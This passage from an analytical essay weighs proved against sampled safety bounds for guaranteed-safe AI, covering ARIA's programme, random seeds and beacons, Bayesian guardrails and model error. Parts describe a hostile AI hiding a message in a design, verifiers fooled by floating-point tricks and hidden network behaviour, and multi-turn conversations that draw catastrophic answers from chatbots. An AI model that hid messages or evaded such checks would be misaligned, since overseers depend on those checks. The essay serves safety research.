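Every b from 1 to 9 gives a valid certificate, but most of these certificates are loose. If the limit is 10⁻⁹, a search that stops at b = 7 yields a correct proof that is too weak to show that the system meets the limit, even though it does. If the search tries b = 10, the checker rejects the certificate. Bad guesses waste time but can't produce a false guarantee, which is why Dalrymple is willing to let powerful, untrusted AI systems do the searching.

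In the toy example, one line of algebra checks every position, and solving a quadratic equation finds the best b. A certificate can also cover a whole range of values of q, so there is no need to know the exact value. These shortcuts aren't available for realistic systems. One method is to train a neural network to serve as V, look for states where its expected value rises, add those states to the training data and try again. The final check still has to cover every state, because a network that passes at a million sampled states might fail at one that wasn't sampled.

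### Certificates for neural controllers

Researchers now use this approach for systems controlled by a neural network. They usually study *reach-avoid* problems, where the system has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region on the way. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that computing the exact probability of success is generally intractable, so a common approach is to search for a function that certifies a lower bound on that probability. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives such certificates, including ones that change over time, for limited and unlimited time horizons.

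*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) studies systems that move continuously under random disturbances. It considers both learning a neural certificate for an existing controller and learning the controller and its certificate together. A valid certificate proves that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where β plays the same role as 9¹⁰ in the toy example. A risk bound of 10⁻⁴ requires a β of 10,000, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires a billion.

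That makes tighter bounds harder to check. If β is a billion, the certificate's score has to rise by a factor of a billion between the starting region and the unsafe one. The steeper the rise, the more finely a checker has to examine the certificate, since a small change of state can produce a large change in score. Working with the logarithm of the score helps. In the toy example, the logarithm of V is a straight line.

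The number of variables is a harder limit. The state of a physical system can vary continuously, so a checker can't go through the states one at a time. The simplest solution is to divide the state space into small cells and prove the condition for each cell as a whole. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells. One with ten variables has 10²⁰, and checking them at a million cells a second would take about three million years. Using large cells where the condition holds easily and small ones only where it is close greatly reduces the number of cells, but its growth with the number of variables remains a serious obstacle. Sampling doesn't face this obstacle in the same form, because the clean-sample rule requires the same number of runs whether the model has two variables or two million, although each run of the larger model takes longer.

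*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* defines a "certificate" as any function whose value is a valid lower bound, and proposes a new equation that is better suited to learning in "black-box" environments, where a learner can sample what happens next but has no formula for it. Nobody can check the condition at every state without that formula, so the learner's output is only a candidate certificate until someone verifies it by other means.

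A power grid, one of ARIA's intended applications, has far more than ten variables. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, expects that it may be intractable to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, she describes neural certificates as a promising alternative and plans to store them alongside the world models they certify. Dalrymple said in his podcast interview that the programme's work on world models was still all theory, with useful tools due at the end of 2027.

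### A fallback that uses random numbers

Dalrymple soon stopped requiring proved bounds. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a revision of the 2024 thesis, replaces the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety" with "Constructing safety by design". In it, he extends the programme's scope "beyond sound bounds" to some estimates that are only sure to be correct in the limit, if the method also includes adversarial training. He still lists proved upper bounds with certificates among the aims, but he adds methods that estimate probabilities while searching for the worst case among the possibilities the model leaves open, and methods whose estimates come with practical limits on their error after a finite amount of computation.

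His reason is that it is uncertain whether AI systems will be able to find the proofs he wants. So the programme would, in parallel, explore "certificates" (his quotation marks) that consist of the record of a randomised algorithm. An auditor would check that the record is valid and that its random numbers match a *random beacon*, a public source of random numbers that anyone can verify.

Requiring a developer to commit in advance to the beacon's next output would stop them from trying many batches of runs and publishing only a clean one, because they would have only one batch to publish. The auditor might still have to repeat the runs. The error chance δ also remains, because even a beacon nobody has tampered with can produce an unlucky sample.

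So the strongest advocate of proved bounds was willing to fund something close to sampled bounds as a second choice. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes certificates only in terms of proofs and neural certificates, and does not mention random records.

Dalrymple also wants more than a proved bound when the AI is superintelligent and might be hostile. If such an AI designs a mask, for example, a bound on the chance that the mask fails doesn't rule out a message hidden in its shape. He proposes specifying the task so tightly, with perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria, that the AI can prove only one design is best. The AI can then hand over that design or refuse, and has no other choice to exploit. He estimates that tasks with unique answers of this kind account for 5 to 12% of GDP. For anything else such an AI might produce, a low proved probability of harm would not be enough by itself.

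### The programme changes direction

The original plan was for AI developers everywhere to adopt a common safety method. A "gatekeeper" would check an AI system's proof before letting it operate, and international agreement would keep anyone from deploying powerful AI without this check. ARIA intended to fund a dedicated organisation to train AI systems for this work.

In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled that part because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Ammann's thesis reports that £18 million earmarked for this training went instead to software tools for modelling and proof.

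The political premise has also weakened. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple went further in the podcast interview, saying that China's effort to make its own advanced chips had ended any prospect of everyone agreeing to slow down. He now expects dangerous AI systems to appear, and hopes that well-behaved ones can use formal proofs to cooperate against them.

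None of this changed the standard of evidence. Ammann still gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and still wants certificates that are much easier to check than to find. The programme's initial focus, however, is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

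The natural theorem to prove about a firewall is that no packet that breaks the rules gets through. This is an absolute guarantee, like the theorems about the seL4 microkernel. Ammann cites the HACMS programme, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood attackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, as evidence that the approach can work. Probabilities enter later, as the guaranteed-safe AI programme moves from software towards power grids, medical devices and other systems with physical parts. Although it set out to prove bounds on probability, it will therefore probably produce absolute proofs about code first.

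### Whether proofs are getting cheaper

People have long preferred testing to proof because proofs take a lot of work. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI has since greatly reduced the effort in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

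Proofs about code should benefit most directly. A program, like a theorem, is an exact object, and the checker clearly shows the AI when a step is wrong. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want such tasks for training, because passing the test cases isn't enough for a model's proof to be accepted.

Stochastic systems are a harder case. In both mathematical projects, the statement was fixed and a human proof already existed. That matters less than it once did, since AI systems now find new proofs too. The larger difference is that the theorem that turns V into a bound on probability is short and only has to be proved once, while for each new controller someone has to find a new V and check it across the whole state space, mostly by numerical computation. An AI's skill at writing proofs doesn't reduce the number of cells to check, which here is 10²⁰.

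An AI system might find a proof that doesn't require checking every combination of values. Dalrymple hopes to do this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part of a system comes with a proof that it behaves well as long as its neighbours do. Suppose a system has 20 variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10⁴⁰ cells. If the system splits into ten parts with two variables each, the total falls to 100,000 cells, and the risks of the parts add up to a bound for the whole. The assumptions about the connections between the parts must be weak enough to be true and strong enough to be useful. Finding them takes ideas, and AI systems that can organise a 15,000-page proof may turn out to be good at it. The method will help only with systems whose parts affect each other in limited ways. In a power grid, one failure can overload the next line and then the one after that,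 so the proof would have to establish that these effects are limited.

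## The view that a sampled bound can count as a guarantee

If nobody can prove that failures in a power grid stay contained, a developer can still simulate the grid a few billion times. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI would count the resulting sampled bound as a guarantee. The field's founding definition gives them some support, as does number theory, where programmers have relied on results of this kind for more than forty years.

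### What the definition lets in

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a "probabilistic bound" as well as a proof certificate, but that phrase could mean a proved bound, so it doesn't settle whether a sampled one qualifies. The footnote in Appendix B that allows a randomised verifier doesn't settle it either, because a program can use random numbers to search for a proof and still report only proofs that pass a check.

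Dickson complained in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates expect failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suné, a formal-methods researcher at the University of Oxford, replied that this was neither accurate nor fair, because the specification can itself contain a probability and verifiers can fall anywhere on a spectrum. Martinez Suné argued that a formal proof of the bound would be very powerful, but that a procedure that computes the bound with a quantifiable rate of convergence would also be "a form of guaranteed quantitative safety verification". Sampling has such a rate, and the Okamoto bound is one formula for it.

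Dickson replied that this definition is so broad that even a verifier that produces no quantitative guarantee technically counts, because that is the lowest level on the paper's scale. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model of the world as one with nearly 100%.

He is probably right about the modelling. Sampling needs a world model as faithful as the one a proof needs, and reduces only the verifier's work. But this doesn't justify settling for 50% confidence or rejecting sampling. Once the model exists, raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

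### Where sampling falls on the ladder

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10, and ask for Levels 8 to 10 where people need strong guarantees. In his revised ARIA thesis, Dalrymple matched four of the upper levels to methods he wanted to fund:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 6 | Uses neural networks to approximate exact reasoning about the world model, while keeping the answers coherent |
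| 7 | Adds an adversarial search for the worst way to resolve the model's nondeterminism |
| 8 | Estimates probabilities with a practical limit on the error after a finite amount of computation |
| 9 | Computes an upper bound on the probability of harm that is always true in the model, with some form of proof certificate |

A sampled bound fits Level 8 best. A formula gives its error after n runs, so the bound doesn't depend on reaching an infinite limit. It falls short of Level 9 because an unlucky sample can make it false.

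The ladder's structure also suggests that sampled bounds belong at Level 8. If an estimate's error limit never failed, adding it to the estimate would give an upper bound that was always true, which is a Level 9 result except for the certificate. Level 8 would therefore cover little unless it included methods whose error limits can fail with some small probability. Dalrymple's thesis supports this reading too, because the random records he was willing to explore as certificates could be "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for a result that lies within a stated margin with probability at least 1 − δ.

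But not every sampled bound qualifies. If Level 8 is meant to include what Level 7 requires, the verifier must also handle nondeterminism. Suppose again that the environment can set q in the toy system to 0.1 or 0.2 at each step. Over 1,000 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fixed sequences of choices, and still more strategies that react to x. No sampler can try them all, and a search for the worst one might miss it.

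Giving two copies of the system the same random numbers, as in the comparison with doing nothing, solves the problem here. The copy in which q is always 0.2 stays at least as close to catastrophe as the copy in which the environment chooses q, so the tester can sample only the first copy. For a risk bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99.9% confidence, 69,000 runs without a catastrophe are enough to cover every strategy the environment could use. The result combines a proof with a sample, and its only chance of error comes from the sampling.

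Realistic models are rarely so orderly, and operators often want a conditional probability, such as the chance of a blackout given today's sensor readings. The simplest method is to simulate many runs and discard those that don't match the readings. If one run in a million matches, getting 69,000 usable runs takes 69 billion simulations. *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that move step by step through histories that fit the readings, wastes fewer runs. But successive draws depend on each other, and for most realistic models nobody can say how long the process must run before its output is representative. A verifier that relies on it without an upper bound on that time drops back to Level 6 or 7.

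### Coin tosses the verifier controls

The comparison that best supports this view is with testing whether a large number is prime, which cryptographic software has to do when it generates keys. The usual method, from Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, uses the fact that only the remainders 1 and −1 (meaning one less than the prime) have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by a prime.

Take 561. Since 560 = 35 × 2⁴, the test picks a base, say 2, raises it to the 35th power, and then squares repeatedly. The remainders on division by 561 are 263, 166, 67 and 1. So the square of 67 leaves 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, and 561 can't be prime. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

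In the Miller–Rabin primality test, some bases fail to reveal that a number is composite, but Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd composite number at most a quarter of them fail. If the bases are chosen at random, such a number passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 40 rounds, that is less than one in 10²⁴.

This holds even if an adversary picks the number, because the only randomness is in the verifier's choice of bases. A sampled bound works the same way. The failure probability p is a fixed property of the world model, just as being composite is a fixed property of 561. The error chance δ limits how often the verifier's random draws will lead to a wrong conclusion about p, and the verifier can make δ arbitrarily small.

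Programmers accept this chance of error even though they could avoid it. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime, and in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a reasonably efficient test with no chance of error. Cryptographic software still mostly uses Miller–Rabin because it is much faster. A software bug or chip fault is far more likely than a one-in-10²⁴ error, and both can also affect a program that checks proofs. Someone who trusts a machine-checked proof therefore has little practical reason to worry about a δ of this size.

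Each draw provides much less evidence in safety testing, however. One round of Miller–Rabin exposes a composite number at least three times in four, whereas one run exposes a system whose failure probability is just above 10⁻⁹ about once in a billion. To support p ≤ 10⁻⁹ with the error chance that Miller–Rabin reaches in 40 rounds, a tester needs about 55 billion clean runs. Even then, the safety test supports only the claim that p is at most ε, which is weaker than the primality test's conclusion that the number is prime, where δ is the only remaining uncertainty. Reducing ε requires proportionally more runs.

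Primality testing also shows that an error bound can fail when the randomness it relies on is missing. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo, Paterson and colleagues (2018) attacked the tests in widely used cryptographic libraries. They built 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL's default test declared prime one time in sixteen, against an advertised error chance of 2⁻⁸⁰. The test ran only two rounds, for which one in sixteen is the worst case. Two rounds are enough for a number drawn at random, because very few large composites fool many bases, but not for a number designed to pass. Several other libraries accepted the attackers' composites every time because their choice of bases was too predictable.

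Omohundro made much the same point about AI in a comment on Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that testing gives "actual probabilistic bounds" when the system's uses follow the same distribution as the tests, but not when it faces an adversary. For adversaries he prefers *branch and bound*, which splits the space of an attacker's possible actions into regions and eliminates each region it can show to be safe.

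His objection allows a verifier to sample the weather but not the attacker's choices, which the verifier must cover by argument. The hybrid argument for the toy system does this. A developer who draws the attacker's choices from a distribution repeats OpenSSL's mistake.

### What a reader of the result has to trust

Philosophers have debated whether mathematicians should accept results like Miller–Rabin's as proofs. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject them. They can't object that such results are uncertain, because they already accept proofs that skip steps, depend on computers, or are too long for anyone to check with much confidence. For example, mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups as complete in the early 1980s, but the proof had a serious gap, which Michael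 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Anyone who relied on the published proof in 1990 took a much larger risk of error than one in 10²⁴.

Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that probabilistic proofs, unlike ordinary ones, are not *transferable*. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the result just by considering the steps. A long proof can be transferable even if it contains mistakes, since the reader has everything the author had. The reader of a probabilistic proof also has to believe that the author chose the bases at random, which the list of bases doesn't show.

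The number 561 illustrates the difference. Ten of its 560 possible bases, including 50, fail to show that it is composite. Someone who wanted to pass 561 off as prime could report that they had tested it with base 50 and found no problem. The arithmetic would be correct, but the report would be worthless because its value depends on how they chose the base.

Easwaran was defending a custom among mathematicians, who mostly have no reason to cheat one another. His point matters more when a company with billions at stake reports to a regulator. For Omohundro, one of the main attractions of formal methods is that a proof is "a specific artifact that anyone can check", so people no longer have to rely on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. If they are given only a count of clean runs, they have to rely on the expert again.

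### Drawing the seed after the system is fixed

An auditor can restore most of what is missing by choosing the random numbers. A simulator normally generates them all from one short number, the *seed*. If the auditor draws the seed and runs the test, the developer cannot pick one that happens to give a good result. The random beacon that Dalrymple proposed could supply the seed instead, so that anyone could repeat the same test.

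The developer has to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the AI system, the world model, the specification and the number of runs before learning the seed. Otherwise the developer could find the runs that fail and patch the system for those runs alone. This could happen without any intention to cheat. An engineer who sees a failure will naturally retrain the system on it, and if the next test uses the same seed, it will repeat a run the system was trained on.

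A new seed for each version fixes that, but each test is then another chance of a false pass, as when a developer keeps discarding failed batches. The remedy is to split the total allowed error probability, δ, across attempts, giving the i-th attempt δ/(i(i + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, regardless of the number of attempts. If δ is 10⁻³, the thousandth attempt gets about 10⁻⁹, which requires only about three times as many runs as a single test at 10⁻³. Honest developers can therefore make many attempts, provided that somebody keeps a public count. Without the count, a developer could register the same system under a thousand names and report only the one that passed.

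Billions of runs generated from a single seed aren't strictly independent, but with a cryptographic random number generator this makes no practical difference. If the generated numbers misled the test noticeably more often than truly random ones would, the test could be used to tell the two apart, which a secure generator rules out. The argument again requires the developer to finalize the system before anyone knows the seed.

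The remaining difficulty is the number of runs to repeat, which is 6.9 billion for a bound of 10⁻⁹. Repeating only a sample of them supports a much weaker bound. If the auditor repeats 6.9 million of the runs, chosen at random, and finds no failures, this supports p ≤ 10⁻⁶ at 99.9% confidence, the same bound that 6.9 million runs of their own would support. Any stronger bound requires trusting the developer's report of the other runs.

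One way round this is a cryptographic tool called a *succinct argument*, a short string that lets a checker verify the result of a long computation without repeating it. A developer could attach one to the claim that all 6.9 billion runs from the beacon's seed were clean. A small program could check it quickly, and the sampled bound would then come with something much closer to a certificate in the strict sense. Under cryptographic assumptions, the argument would prove that the developer ran the test correctly, though not that p ≤ ε. The main obstacle is that producing such an argument takes many times more computation than the runs themselves. For a detailed world model, paying an independent auditor to repeat the runs will usually be cheaper.

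The lucky-seed objection has a good answer, but that answer is a procedure that somebody has to enforce. A proof doesn't need this enforcement, because an auditor can accept it even from a dishonest developer who secretly made ten thousand attempts to find it.

### Bengio's bounds, where the world supplies the luck

All this assumes that the verifier has one world model and can sample from it freely. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 definition, has worked on the case where nobody knows which of many models is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues bound the probability that an action violates the specification under the true but unknown hypothesis about the world. They want to compute this bound for each situation while the AI is running, so that a guardrail can block any action whose bound is too high.

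Their method starts with a prior weight on every hypothesis and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If the data really come from the true hypothesis, the reciprocal of its weight is a nonnegative supermartingale, like the danger score V in the toy system's certificate, so Ville's inequality applies again. The chance that the true hypothesis ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ. A guardrail can therefore keep every hypothesis above that threshold and report the highest probability of harm among them. (Bengio and colleagues choose the set of hypotheses slightly differently, but for the same reason.)

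Suppose the toy system has either q = 0.1 or q = 0.2, each hypothesis has a prior weight of one half, and q = 0.1 is true. With δ = 10⁻³, the guardrail drops a hypothesis when its weight falls below 0.0005. At first it has to report a failure probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, the value for q = 0.2. If x rises 20 times in the first 200 steps, the weight on q = 0.2 is about 0.00065, still too high to drop. After 300 steps with 30 rises, the weight is about 0.00002, so the guardrail drops q = 0.2 and the reported bound falls to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that the guardrail ever drops the true hypothesis is at most one in a thousand, no matter how long it runs.

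This δ has the same form as a tester's, but it comes from the possibility that the world happened to produce misleading data, and the verifier can't draw a new history. The verifier can still make δ smaller by requiring stronger evidence before dropping a hypothesis, and the number of steps needed again grows logarithmically in 1/δ. With δ = 10⁻²⁴, the guardrail would need about 1,500 typical steps to drop q = 0.2, rather than about 200.

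The result rests on the strong assumptions that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the guardrail knows a lower limit on its prior weight, which it needs to set the threshold. If q is really 0.3, which isn't on the list, the data will favour 0.2, and the guardrail will keep reporting 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ when the true figure is about 220 times higher. Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent observations, a suitably cautious hypothesis eventually predicts at least as much harm as the true one. They don't say how much data this takes, so this guarantee is asymptotic. The version with δ holds at every step, which is closer to what Level 8 requires.

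In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. The design combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions, and it is supposed to have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for AI systems that act. Exact Bayesian weights for any rich set of theories require far too much computation, so neural networks would have to approximate them. The δ in the theorem doesn't cover errors in that approximation. Until somebody can limit those errors too, the theorem would apply only to an ideal version of the guardrail, and there would be only test results for the version that runs.

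### Certificates for language models

Researchers also issue statistical certificates for existing chatbots. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues examine multi-turn conversations, in which a user may approach a dangerous request gradually. They build a graph that links queries with similar meanings and generate conversations by random walks on it. In other versions, they draw the queries independently or adapt the next query when the model refuses. They count the conversations that lead to a catastrophic answer and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of such a conversation. For the worst model they tested, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70%.

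That number shows that the model is dangerous, even to someone who doubts that real users behave like a random walk. A model that gives catastrophic answers in most of these conversations has a serious fault, whatever its failure rate in use. A claim of safety would have to rest on the upper end of an interval, and that claim would depend heavily on which conversations were sampled.

Small samples also give high upper bounds. Fifty conversations without a failure support only p ≤ 5.8% at 95% confidence. Reaching 10⁻⁴ at 99.9% confidence takes about 69,000, which a large developer could easily run. But a service with a billion conversations a day could meet that bound and still produce 100,000 catastrophic answers daily. To reach 10⁻⁹, the developer would have to simulate 6.9 billion conversations, about as many as the service has in a week, and then decide which ones contain a catastrophe.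 Another language model would have to read them. If it misses half of all failures at random, the true bound is twice the reported one. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the sample gives no evidence of how often that kind occurs.

Other certificates are not presented as guarantees. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "Trust Certificate" for AI agents in banks, insurers and hospitals, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. They generate test scenarios from formal descriptions of each industry's rules, and write that simulation provides "statistical evidence rather than formal guarantees". The certificate is machine-verifiable and ties the test results to one version of the agent. This helps against a developer who tests one system and deploys another, but it doesn't show that the tests were good enough.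 In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, their method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative that builds scenarios around imaginary users.

Tuan and Sanyal also describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Correcting the rule produces a new version of the agent, which a certificate tied to the old version does not cover. A sampled bound also applies only to the version tested, so every update needs a new full-size sample unless the developer can prove that the change does not affect safety.

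## The view that doubt about the model outweighs the choice of method

Proved and sampled bounds both hold only in the world model. Some critics think doubt about the model is so great that it hardly matters which kind of bound a developer reports.

One wrong number in the toy system is enough to show the problem. The original certificate assumes that q is 0.1 and proves a risk of at most 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If q is really 0.2, the risk is 4⁻¹⁰, about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is some 3,300 times the proved figure. The proof contains no mistake. It relies on the danger score V not rising on average, and with q = 0.2 the expected score nearly doubles at each step:

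0.2 × 9V(x) + 0.8 × V(x)/9 ≈ 1.89V(x).

A sampled bound goes wrong for the same reason. The tester who simulated the model 20.7 billion times, saw six failures and reported p ≤ 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ has understated the real risk by a factor of about 1,100. More runs would only bring the bound closer to the model's wrong figure. The tester who stopped after a million clean runs reported p ≤ 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is still correct because that bound is loose enough to stay above the real risk.

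Much smaller errors also matter, since the real risk exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁹ once q is above about 0.112. An engineer can measure q, but something the model leaves out is harder to notice. If an unmodelled fault sends x straight to 10 in one run in a million, the risk is at least one in a million however small q is.

### Whether anyone can build a good enough model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that when a proof depends on a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world closely enough. At that point, he would rather the developer worked directly on *threat modelling*, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He likes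 formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks some of its advocates claim too much. For example, he thinks a DNA synthesiser that could verify its products are safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson objects that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology from which to deduce what an AI system will do to people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also argues that even perfect rules need data about the starting state. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson adds that engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but that by one estimate software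 accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Omohundro replied that the relevant physics is known. He wrote that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have well-tested models built on them. Another commenter offered to bet against this, arguing that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure without experiments. Even if Omohundro is right about the fundamental laws, engineers' models take many of their numbers from experiments, and those numbers can be wrong or fail to apply.

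The advocates largely agree with Dickson about starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI only has to predict what happens under the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit.

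How much doubt about the model matters depends on the specification. A system can check DNA orders against a fixed list without a model of the human body. Guaranteeing that the products will never hurt anyone would require such a model, and the critics are right that nobody is close to having one.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A critic doesn't have to show that the model is wrong, because a small chance of error can be enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

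P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. This correction matters only because the report's figure is so low, and it would make no practical difference to an estimate of 10%.

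One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many other flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high. A world model for an AI system could fail in the same way.

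The main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999, physicists used data on cosmic rays and exploding stars to argue that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the risk bound. For the risk from a flawed argument to be as small as the bound, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

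The argument turned out to have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived, even if most planets were destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. But their corrected bound, 10⁻¹² per year, was lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula depends heavily on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate.

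Ord and colleagues admit this in their discussion of the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster occurs must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without further argument would be overconfident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there, but no one can be nearly that sure that an argument contains no mistakes.

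The published safety case, which Mangano co-wrote, was better than one would expect from that number. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge. It also argued that if they did shed their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues recommend backing up arguments in this way because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything rests on a mistake.

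For guaranteed-safe AI, this suggests that building a second world model may be more useful than replacing the first model's sampled bound with a proof. If two models each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the same kind of undetected dangerous error, and the errors are independent, the chance that both contain it is one in a million. In practice the chance will be higher, because two teams that learned from the same textbooks will share some of their mistakes.

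### Errors in the tools

The calculations can also go wrong, whether the verifier proves its bounds or samples them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that each run across several computers and had been proved correct by their developers. Of the 16 bugs found, two were in the specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the unverified code that connects each program to the network and disk. In one case, a server crashed when a request arrived in parts because the developers had assumed each request would arrive in one piece. Two of the tool bugs could have made a verifier accept incorrect programs.

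Most of these bugs are small-scale model errors, because the proofs assumed a network or disk that behaved better than real ones do. But in eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the communication protocols that the developers had verified, while mature unverified systems had many. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells software testing, also credits formal specifications with preventing many bugs but warns that production code is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions.

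A further problem is that many neural network verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed a picture until a verifier could only just certify that no small change to it would alter the network's answer. They then looked for the picture within the certified range that was closest to changing the answer, and made random adjustments to it of up to two parts in ten million. This produced pictures that were still within the certified range but changed the network's answer.

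Some verifiers do allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this isn't enough. These verifiers bound the output a network would give under exact arithmetic, while a deployed network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the hardware uses a particular order or precision.

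A tester could catch this trick by running the network with the same hardware and settings as in deployment. Random tests would be much less likely to turn up Jia and Rinard's pictures, which take a deliberate search to find.

Statistical model checkers also have errors. Budde and colleagues surveyed their default methods for estimating probabilities. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs use a sound method in that case, but only two of the ten that can choose the number themselves use a sound method when they do so. In an example of estimating an average instead of a probability, a standard "95%" interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time. The average depended on a rare outcome with a large value, so samples that missed the outcome gave intervals that were far too low.

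This problem is easier to fix than the others, because sound formulas have existed for decades and one of the tools has already switched to them. But real networks deliver requests in pieces, and a better formula or checker will not reveal that.

### Discounting a proof for model error

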